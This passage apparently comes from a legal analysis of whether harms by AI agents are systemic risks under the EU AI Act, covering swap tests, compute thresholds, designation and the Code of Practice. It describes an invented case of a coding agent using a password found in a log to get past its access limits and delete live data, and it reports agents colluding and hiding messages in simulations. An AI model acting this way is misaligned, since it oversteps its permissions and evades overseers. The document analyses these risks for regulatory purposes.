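The best objection to a broad "yes" is that it would make the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" redundant. If every harm done by an agent counted whenever the agent ran on a frontier model, a payroll agent that misread a date would meet the capability condition merely because its owner had bought the best model available. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter come closest to this objection when they ask to limit the duties to frontier-specific risks, but they didn't direct that request at agents. Their chapter lists the abilities to operate autonomously and to plan over long periods among the possible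 sources of systemic risk. Using their position to exclude agents is again a reconstruction, which they would probably reject.

Given this objection, being an agent is not enough to be covered. The answer could still be a more limited "yes", which would require a provider to show or rule out that the frontier model adds to the harm.

### Swapping the model

One can test what the frontier model adds by replacing it with a weaker one and keeping everything else the same. The Act doesn't prescribe this test, but it follows from the capability condition. If the harm is just as likely and severe with the weaker model, it is hard to call that harm specific to high-impact capabilities.

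Deleting a database is a good example because it has happened on a large scale. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, triggering a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The following cases are simpler and invented, including their numbers.

An online shop tells its coding agent to clear old test data. The shop has given the agent one password that opens both the test database and the live one, and the scaffolding doesn't require human approval for deletions. The agent picks the wrong database and deletes all customer records. A tester then builds a copy of the set-up and runs the same instruction 1,000 times each with the frontier model and a weaker one. The frontier model deletes the live records 4 times, and the weaker model 30 times.

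Based on these numbers, the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Deleting a database takes one short command, which weak models can also write, and the better model makes the mistake less often. Most of the danger comes from the shop's password and the missing approval step. The laboratory could surely make its model even more careful, but under Article 3(65), a model doesn't pose a systemic risk just because it could be improved.

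In a variation of this example, the agent's password opens only the test database. The frontier model can't complete part of its task, so in 12 of 1,000 runs it searches the server, finds an administrator's password in an old log file, uses it to get into the live database, and deletes the customer records and their backups. The weaker model reports that it lacks access and stops, or tries a few things that don't work, and the live data survive every time.

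The shop was careless here too, because it left a password in a log file. But only the frontier model does the damage, even though the tools, permissions and carelessness are the same for both models. The harm depends on the model's ability to find a way around an obstacle, so the capability condition is met even on the narrow reading of "specific to". The laboratory could have discovered this behaviour by giving the model a terminal and a task it was blocked from completing, whereas the shop had little reason to expect it.

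A risk can pass the swap test without being systemic. The loss of one shop's records has no significant impact on the Union market and doesn't spread at scale. The risk could become systemic if the same model ran in agents at thousands of companies, or at a cloud provider that many others depend on. The Kiro outage shows that one deletion can affect far more people than those who gave the instruction. But the outage alone doesn't show whether a weaker model would have done the same.

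### Where the swap test misleads

A count of harmful runs can hide how the runs differ. In the first case, the weaker model deleted the live records 30 times and the frontier model 4 times. Suppose all 30 deletions were slips that the shop could undo from its backups in an hour, while in 2 of its 4 runs the frontier model also found and erased the backups. The frontier model would have fewer harmful runs but still create a danger that the weaker model doesn't. Because severity matters as well as frequency, a tester should compare the models separately on each route to harm.

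The test also keeps permissions fixed, although in practice people give capable agents more access and check them less. Suppose 50 companies would give the weaker model access to their live databases and 20,000 would give it to the frontier model. If each company ran the same task once, at the error rates in the first case, the weaker model would cause 1.5 deletions (50 × 3%) and the frontier model 80 (20,000 × 0.4%). The frontier model would therefore cause far more damage overall, even though it makes far fewer mistakes per task.

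This is a real effect of capability, and the swap test misses it completely. But if it were enough on its own, every ordinary mistake by a popular agent would become specific to high-impact capabilities, because good products are popular, and the condition would again exclude very little. It seems better to count wide adoption as part of the impact on the market and to ask separately whether advanced capabilities contribute to the harm itself. They might, for example, if the model's work looks so convincing that human reviewers no longer catch its errors.

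Conversely, some errors make a risk look more specific to frontier models than it is. Developers often tune scaffolding to one model. Another model in the same scaffolding may fail at everything, including the harmful part, because it writes commands in the wrong format. That failure would be little evidence about the model's capability. In a fair test, evaluators adapt the scaffolding to the weaker model and make a serious effort to get its best performance.

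A swap also changes the model's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. A weaker model may be easily able to use the administrator's password but leave it alone because its developer trained it to respect access limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code asks providers to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and to affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do. These can be sources of systemic risk under Article 55. But Article 3(65) mentions only capabilities, so a harmful propensity that any model could have isn't enough by itself to make a risk systemic. Testing several weaker models from different developers helps to separate the effects of capability from those of propensity.

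The weaker model used for comparison has to be below the frontier, and preferably one that people can obtain. A rival's equally advanced model is unsuitable because its capabilities are high-impact too. If such comparisons were allowed, two laboratories with equally dangerous models could each point to the other's model and conclude that neither had created a systemic risk.

### When no single agent does the harm

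The swap test depends on identifying the agent that did the damage. That may be impossible when harm arises only from the interaction of many agents and no single model produces anything harmful. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes three ways this can happen: agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with competing goals may harm each other or outsiders, and agents may collude against customers or the public.

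The standard example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, which predates language models. A single sell order set off a chain of reactions among automated trading programs and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes. Nugteren points out that no individual program malfunctioned.

Nugteren also cites a 2024 experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt that combined two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together the models produced software with security flaws in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when either worked alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to the interaction, which slightly overstates its role, because the experiment was about misuse. An adversary splits up a task and gives the hard but harmless parts to the stronger model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. The experiment therefore isn't evidence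 that agents start causing harm on their own. It does show that testing each model separately can miss a danger, and that a strong model can contribute capability to a harmful task even if everything it writes is harmless.

Simulations give better evidence of agents misbehaving together. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of British regulators, published a paper in March 2026 describing agents that fixed prices, colluded and hid messages in ordinary text without their users knowing. Some of this behaviour came from frontier models already in commercial use, though so far only in simulations.

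When identifying systemic risks, providers who follow the Code have to consider a model's tendency to collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems. The Code's safety chapter also lists techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These techniques are only examples of possible safeguards, and providers may choose others, but Nugteren incorrectly describes them as a requirement.

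Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Code for giving no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise between agents, or on whether model providers bear any responsibility for them. Nugteren argues that testing a model's tendencies can't detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. A provider also can't test its model against every agent it might interact with.

The wording of Article 3(65) doesn't rule these harms out. It refers to the capabilities of general-purpose AI *models*, in the plural, and doesn't require any single output to be harmful. The plural is weak evidence, since laws often use it for any member of a class. But a crash that spread across European markets would easily have a significant impact on the Union market, and the laboratory's duty extends to risks from the use of its model.

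The capability condition is again the main obstacle. Simple trading programs were enough to cause the Flash Crash, and Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins. If such simple software can already cause crashes and push up prices, those harms aren't specific to frontier models, even if frontier models could cause them too. A provider would have to look for a risk that advanced agents add. Secret coordination through ordinary-looking text is a plausible candidate, because it requires agents that write well enough to hide a message and understand enough to find it.

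Replacing one model at a time with a weaker one is a poor way to test whether a risk depends on advanced capabilities. Suppose agents from 20 laboratories trade on the same market and start a crash together. If a tester replaces any one laboratory's model, the other 19 still cause the crash, so every laboratory could show that its own model made no difference. The tester has to replace all 20 at once. If the crash then disappears, the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the models taken together, but the test doesn't show how much of the risk each laboratory has to address.

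Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each party can observe. Model providers would document what they know about how their models interact and disclose where they haven't tested this, while the companies that build and use agents would do most of the testing in their own settings. Nugteren would leave some harms, such as agents that behave like a cartel, to competition law. The proposal is sensible, but it requires rather little of model providers. Nearly all widely used agents run on three model families, so many interactions will be between copies of the same model or closely related models. A provider can test hundreds of these against each other without anyone's permission, so it would be hard to call the results unforeseeable.

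Interactions between the models of different laboratories are much harder to study, even after a failure. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts had the full records, but they still needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and marked 15–30% of the cases as uncertain. After a real incident, each company would see only its own logs. The laboratories would report to the AI Office, while the providers of high-risk systems would report to national authorities, so nobody would receive all the information.

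Testing before release can't fill that gap, because the mix of agents keeps changing. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) presents a policy brief on agents in which the European policy committee of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, recommends continuous oversight of AI. For now, a laboratory that tests its model against copies of itself but not against competitors' agents can't tell whether it has done enough to meet Article 55.

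## Which models carry the duty, and what if an agent runs on a smaller one?

Harm done by an agent can meet every condition in Article 3(65) without anyone having a duty under Article 55, because only providers of systemic-risk models have that duty. Article 51 determines which models count as systemic-risk models.

Conversely, membership of the class doesn't make every risk of a model systemic. Article 51 sorts models, while Article 3(65) sorts risks.

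### Two ways into the class

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026.

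Capabilities are hard to measure, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The total number of these operations is called training compute, which *Recital 111* of the Act describes as one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time the Act entered into force.

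A model above the compute threshold is in the systemic-risk class unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, but a model below the threshold may still belong there because of its capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model joins the class as soon as it meets either the compute condition or the capability condition. The Article 55 duties would therefore apply to a model that matched the most advanced models with less training compute than the threshold, even without a decision by the Commission.

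In practice, it would be hard to hold its provider to them. The guidelines leave the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities to later legislation, and for now they link the duty to notify the Commission to amounts of compute. A provider whose model falls below those amounts could plausibly say it didn't know the model was in the class.

### Calculating training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines accept a simple estimate:

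compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. The 6 stands for the operations per parameter for each token, roughly two when the model processes the token and roughly four when the training program works backwards through the model to correct it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? |
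| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The models with 3.8 billion and 600 million parameters are real, though the European Commission describes them without naming them. The smaller one took more compute to train because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens. Likewise, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the compute threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so a "small" model can still fall under the presumption.

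Providers can also estimate compute from the number of chips they use. At the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the guidelines assume in an example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. With either method, the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Laboratories plan their computing budgets in advance, so the guidelines call for the estimate before the main training run starts. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before anyone can test what it does inside an agent.

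### Why agents strain the test

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. One cause is that newer models do more computation when they are used. OpenAI's o1, for example, reasons at length before it answers. Training a model to reason this way counts towards the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the reasoning itself doesn't, because recital 111 includes only computation that improves the model before deployment. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes a million tokens during one task performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations (2 × 70 billion × 1 million), and none of them count towards the threshold, however many such tasks it does.

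Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates a bigger gap. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large "parent" model from the small model's total. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the table writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 8.1 × 10²³ operations, which count toward the total. If the small model trains on 10 trillion tokens in all, that adds 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, even though training the parent model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

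The gap may be narrower for a laboratory's own small models. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries between models less clear. The AI Office could use this to treat a distilled model as a version of its parent. But the Commission also says the two can be separate models, so the question is open. The argument fails if a different company distilled the model.

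Scaffolding does not increase a model's training compute. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission accepts that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

It is hard to say how much scaffolding adds. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment in its own offices with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and that performance improved substantially. But Anthropic changed the model and the scaffolding together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Regulators can't simply add scaffolding to the formula without an agreed way to convert improvements in it into extra training compute.

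Training compute still matters. Erben and colleagues consider it the best measure available before release, because a model trained with much less compute is limited in what it can learn. The three model families behind most widely used agents also come from frontier developers, although those families include smaller models.

Capable agents on small models again raise the problem that a risk may no longer count as systemic under Article 3(65) once cheaper models can create it. In the worst case, neither the frontier laboratories nor the small model's provider would have to assess it. This doesn't happen if the small model itself performs at frontier level, because it then has high-impact capabilities regardless of its training cost. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators test the small model as a plain chatbot or inside a well-built agent.

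### Designation by the Commission

The Act's main remedy for a dangerous model below the compute threshold is for the Commission to designate it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Under Article 90(1)(a), the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, but the Commission doesn't have to follow it.

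The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Point (e), the most important for agents, covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, scalability and the tools it can access. Point (f) concerns the model's impact on the internal market through its reach, which the Commission must presume to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model. Point (g) adds the number of registered end-users.

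If tools counted as part of the agent rather than the model, the reference to tools in point (e) would cover little. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release or when deployers interact with it. The Commission could therefore rely on how the model performs in real agents, provided it shows that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those at the frontier.

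Designation based on reach alone is harder to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk. Suppose 50,000 European companies run office agents on a cheap model that is years behind the frontier. Its impact might be enough for designation. But Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission reasons in its guidelines that a provider can disprove systemic risk by showing that its model lacks such capabilities. On a strict reading of the definition, the provider would owe the Article 55 duties without having any systemic risk to assess.

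A court would probably avoid that result, since recital 111 expressly mentions significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's research centre has also published an external study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, which proposes a way to measure reach and looks at risks, such as bias, that matter once many people use a model. Still, the provider of a popular but weak model has a good argument from the wording of Article 3(65).

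Designation may also come too late. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so the Commission can't fine the provider for skipping a risk assessment before then. But if a provider should have notified the Commission under Article 52 and didn't, its duties run from the moment the model met the condition, and the failure to notify can itself lead to a fine.

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

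### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, it can argue, with evidence, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most obvious argument is that the model is much less capable than the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it, which benchmark results could show. The Commission strongly advises providers to include other relevant information, such as expected tool use and how much text the model can handle at once. Weak results from testing the model only as a chatbot would therefore not be very convincing if the provider expects customers to let it run commands in a terminal.

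In principle, a provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that they don't create systemic risk. But it can't base this argument on safeguards. If the provider trains its model to refuse requests for cyber-attacks, the Commission treats the refusals as a way of reducing the risk under Article 55, not as a reason to exempt the model.

The duties still apply while the Commission considers these arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A new way of using the model in agents could be such a change, at least if it made the model far more capable than the provider had predicted.

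If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, its provider must instead wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

### Pressure to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can now get the same capability with less compute, but most of the pressure has been to raise it.

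Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators with limited staff to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and perhaps tying it to the largest known training runs. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, MLex, 2025).

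If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the 405-billion-parameter model in the table would no longer fall under the presumption. That may be sensible for an ageing chatbot, but many more agents would then run on models that carry the duty only if someone proves their capabilities or the Commission designates them. Erben and colleagues point to designation as the backstop for models the threshold misses, so a higher threshold would need a Commission willing to designate them.

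LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked criteria for systemic risk lower. If these are the criteria in Annex XIII, that order is unfortunate for regulating agents, because clearer criteria would make it easier to designate models below a higher threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵, and Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a compliance company's copy of the provision, describes it as unchanged since its adoption.

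Benchmarks could eventually supplement compute. One study in the research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines results from many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability, which regulators could use to identify frontier models. This would identify a distilled model that performs well despite being trained with little compute. It would reflect the effect of scaffolding only if testers ran the benchmarks with good scaffolding.

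### When adapting a model makes a company its provider

A start-up can become a model provider by fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, but not by writing scaffolding. The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

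Few start-ups come close to this threshold. To use a third of the original compute on the 405-billion-parameter model, a start-up would have to train it on a further 5.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens of recorded agent sessions takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute. In an article on the draft guidelines, Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties.

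A company that crosses the line with a systemic-risk model takes on the Article 55 duties for the modified version and must notify the Commission. Heavy modification could also bring a smaller model into the systemic-risk class. The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Training it on another 9 trillion tokens would add about 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is more than a third of the original, and bring the total to just over 10²⁵. The guidelines suggest that the original compute counts toward this total, because they include the compute used to train any existing parameters that a model builds on.

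The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger, since a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals or teach it to use hacking tools. But the rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed the systemic risk. Who controls the parameters may also matter. If the start-up fine-tunes the model through the laboratory's online service and never holds the parameters, the Commission might attribute the modification to the laboratory.

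The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the laboratory should consider ordinary fine-tuning for agents in its own assessment. But if the original model isn't classified as having systemic risk, neither the laboratory nor the start-up has to make that assessment unless the modified model qualifies or the Commission designates one of the two models.

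## What does the Code of Practice tell providers to treat as systemic?

A provider subject to the Article 55 duties still has to decide which of its model's risks are systemic. Article 3(65) is too vague to settle many cases, so most providers work from the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires signatories to identify these risks using both an open-ended search and a fixed list of four risks.

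### The search and the list

In the search, a provider lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It has to consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, reports of serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. The provider then examines the characteristics and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

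Under the Code's fixed list, every signatory with a systemic-risk model must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Even a provider that is certain its model can't help make nuclear weapons must assess that risk, though a short assessment may be enough.

According to Chair AI Regulation, Karathanasis feared that providers could evade the rules by denying that a significant risk is systemic. The list limits this evasion. Signatories can still deny that a risk is systemic when they search for other risks, but not for the four listed risks.

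For every risk it identifies, the provider has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

### The four listed risks

| Risk | Core of the definition | What the Code includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Enabling "attacks or accidents" of these kinds | Making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the damage they could do |
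| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Possible causes, such as misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and building or improving AI autonomously |
| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Making attacks significantly easier or more damaging, for example by automating the search for security flaws or by scaling up attacks |
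| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Significantly better persuasion, deception or personal targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people can't detect it |

These definitions help interpret "specific to" in Article 3(65). In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs left open whether a weaker model has to be incapable of the harm, but three of their four definitions use "significantly" to describe how much a model adds to what people can already do. Because that is a difference of degree, the drafters must have accepted the broad reading, at least for these risks.

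None of the definitions mentions agents, but two largely describe what agents do. A model needs tools to run and scale up a cyberattack by itself. Loss of control is also hard to imagine with a chatbot that only returns text, because the user can end the chat. By contrast, such a chatbot can give dangerous advice on biology or manipulate someone in conversation.

The definition of loss of control sets no minimum scale, so on its own it could cover an office agent that keeps booking meeting rooms after its owner has told it to stop. But the chapter instructs signatories, in case of doubt, to interpret the list in the light of Article 3(65) and of the probability and severity of harm. Such an agent is therefore not a systemic risk unless the same behaviour could do much greater damage elsewhere.

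Ordinary accidents are missing from the list. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files, but stops when somebody tells it to, none of the four definitions clearly applies. A provider would have to find that risk through the search.

### What the search covers

Appendix 1 of the chapter sets out five types of risk, which are the five interests in Article 3(65). It also gives examples of these types that providers must draw on when they compile their list of risks. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to critical infrastructure, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. None of the types or examples refers to agents, though agents could contribute to most of them.

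The Code then lists three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act's conditions of capability, market impact and spread. Its wording resolves an ambiguity in the Act, at least for signatories, by specifying that the *impact* on the market must be able to spread across the value chain. This is also the most natural reading of the Act's German text.

The appendix gives reach a smaller role than the Act does. Under Article 3(65), a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach, even without harm to one of the five interests. The appendix lists reach only as one of six "contributing characteristics", so a risk that is systemic purely because a model is widely used has no obvious place there unless it also counts as a risk to society as a whole.

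The other five contributing characteristics describe risks that grow with capability, develop quickly, set off chain reactions, are hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. These don't mention agents either, but the risk of an agent erasing a company's backups within seconds fits at least two of them. The chapter doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one has.

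Agents are much more prominent among the 37 possible *sources* of systemic risk, which the appendix divides into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do), and affordances and other circumstances. In the table below, an entry counts as describing agents if it concerns autonomous action, planning over many steps, tool use, human supervision or dealings with other AI systems. By this test, 14 of the 37 do, though some entries are borderline.

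| Sources | Entries that describe agents | Other entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously; long-term planning; evading human oversight; copying, improving or modifying itself; automating AI research; using tools, including a computer; controlling physical systems | Cyber-attacks; CBRN and other weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; learning new tasks; reasoning about itself; handling images, audio and video |
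| Propensities | Acting without regard for legal duties; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI; failing to coordinate with other AI | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucination; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance |
| Affordances and circumstances | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI | Scalability; release strategy; removable guardrails; risk of theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerable surroundings; lack of transparency; inappropriate use |

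The features in the middle column are only sources of risk. A model that can use a computer for hours without help has several of them, but the provider still has to connect them to a harm that meets the three essential characteristics.

Suppose pharmacies across Europe let agents order their medicines, and most of these agents run on the same model. A false rumour of a shortage spreads online, the agents all buy up the same antibiotic, and hospitals run out. This is a risk to public health. Its sources include autonomy, interactions between agents and the number of users, and the harm develops quickly and sets off further shortages. A shortage across Europe would have a significant impact on the market. But a simple ordering program that reacts to news could make the same mistake, so the provider might conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and not treat it as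 systemic.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on evidence, such as whether the better model was more easily fooled or whether pharmacists had stopped checking its orders. The provider must describe its search in the Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office for each model, so the office can at least ask why a particular risk is missing.

### Testing with tools before release

The chapter's testing rules have the most practical consequences for agents, because a provider can't rely on its model's answers in a chat window. Testers have to draw out the most the model can do, for example by adapting its scaffolding, its tools and the computation it can use while working. At a minimum, they have to be as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested. They also have to match the scaffolding and tools the provider expects customers to use.

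Expected use includes products that the provider is planning or considering. It also includes what other companies already do with similar models, if the provider knows about it and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. Suppose a provider has never built an agent and only sells online access to its model. If it knows that start-ups use a rival's similar model in coding agents, it has to test its own model with access to a terminal.

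This partly answers Gardhouse and Oueslati's question about what a provider must cover when it considers "foreseeable" integration into agents. The rule clearly covers common set-ups but gives much less guidance on unusual ones, such as a model connected to both a laboratory robot and a payment account.

The chapter suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather background information. It doesn't expressly require a comparison with a weaker model, so a provider that needs one has to add it.

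The provider must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if they are. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, including one tier that the model hasn't reached. For example, a model might reach a cyber offence tier if it can use a terminal to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The provider must also leave a safety margin, partly because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withhold the model.

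This is a serious obligation, but each provider chooses its own risk tiers. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024), tiers were to be comparable across companies where possible. The final text requires providers to justify their tiers but drops the comparability provision. Two providers could therefore test equally capable models in the same way and reach different decisions about release.

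The assessment continues after release. A provider must update its Model Report if new tools or a new kind of integration materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. When the provider makes the change, such as by giving its model control of customers' browsers, it must complete the new assessment before offering the change on the market. When a start-up makes the change, the provider has a reasonable time to complete the assessment after learning about it. Providers that run agents on their own models must also monitor the model inside those agents.

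### From six mandatory risks to four

The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third followed in March 2025, and the final text in July. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six mandatory risks in the first draft, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* includes economic security among the further risks that providers were only to consider.

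| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
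| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Economic harm | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Under the final text, a signatory must draw on the examples in Appendix 1 when it compiles its list of possible risks, so calling them "optional" is slightly misleading. But it doesn't have to conclude that any of them is systemic.

Discrimination is the only risk that moved from the mandatory to the optional list. The drafters moved it even though, in the second draft, they had worried that a model could pass illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products built on it. That is a near-textbook case of harm spreading "across the value chain", and a clearer one than a biological weapon.

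Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, say they shortened the list because they wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities and thought that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt better with some of the risks they had considered.

Only the reason about capabilities is an interpretation of Article 3(65). The definition doesn't exclude risks that other laws also cover. The existence of those laws is a reason for setting priorities in a voluntary code, but a provider can't use it to show that discrimination, or any harm done by agents, falls outside the definition.

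It is unclear who pressed for the change. The drafters received 336 responses to the second draft and say they restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. But they don't name any company, government or campaign group that wanted discrimination off the mandatory list. In its survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office had asked which risks to add to the main list and promised to keep the answers confidential.

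The description of agents became more detailed even as the mandatory list became shorter. The second draft already listed autonomy and long-term planning as capabilities that could cause systemic risk, but it mentioned tools only as part of a model's circumstances. The third draft also listed as capabilities using tools (including a computer), controlling physical systems and evading human oversight, and all three are in the final text. So the drafters focused more narrowly on advanced capabilities but did not exclude agents.

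The definition of loss of control also became broader in one respect. The third draft referred to autonomous models whose behaviour might result in large-scale threats to safety or security, or in other systemic risks. The final definition drops the word "autonomous" and the reference to scale.

The second and third drafts both mentioned that models used in "agentic AI systems" might need an additional set of measures. The final chapter has no such set and uses the term "AI agents" only once, in its list of possible safeguards. The drafters evidently thought that their subject included agents but hadn't worked out special rules for them. This is useful evidence of how specialists understood "systemic risk" a year after the Act became law, but much weaker evidence of what the legislators meant, since the drafters were independent experts selected by the AI Office.

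### The Code's legal weight

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice, which should cover the types and sources of systemic risk, among other subjects. The four risks listed in the Code therefore have some basis in the Act, but the Act doesn't give the Code the force of law.

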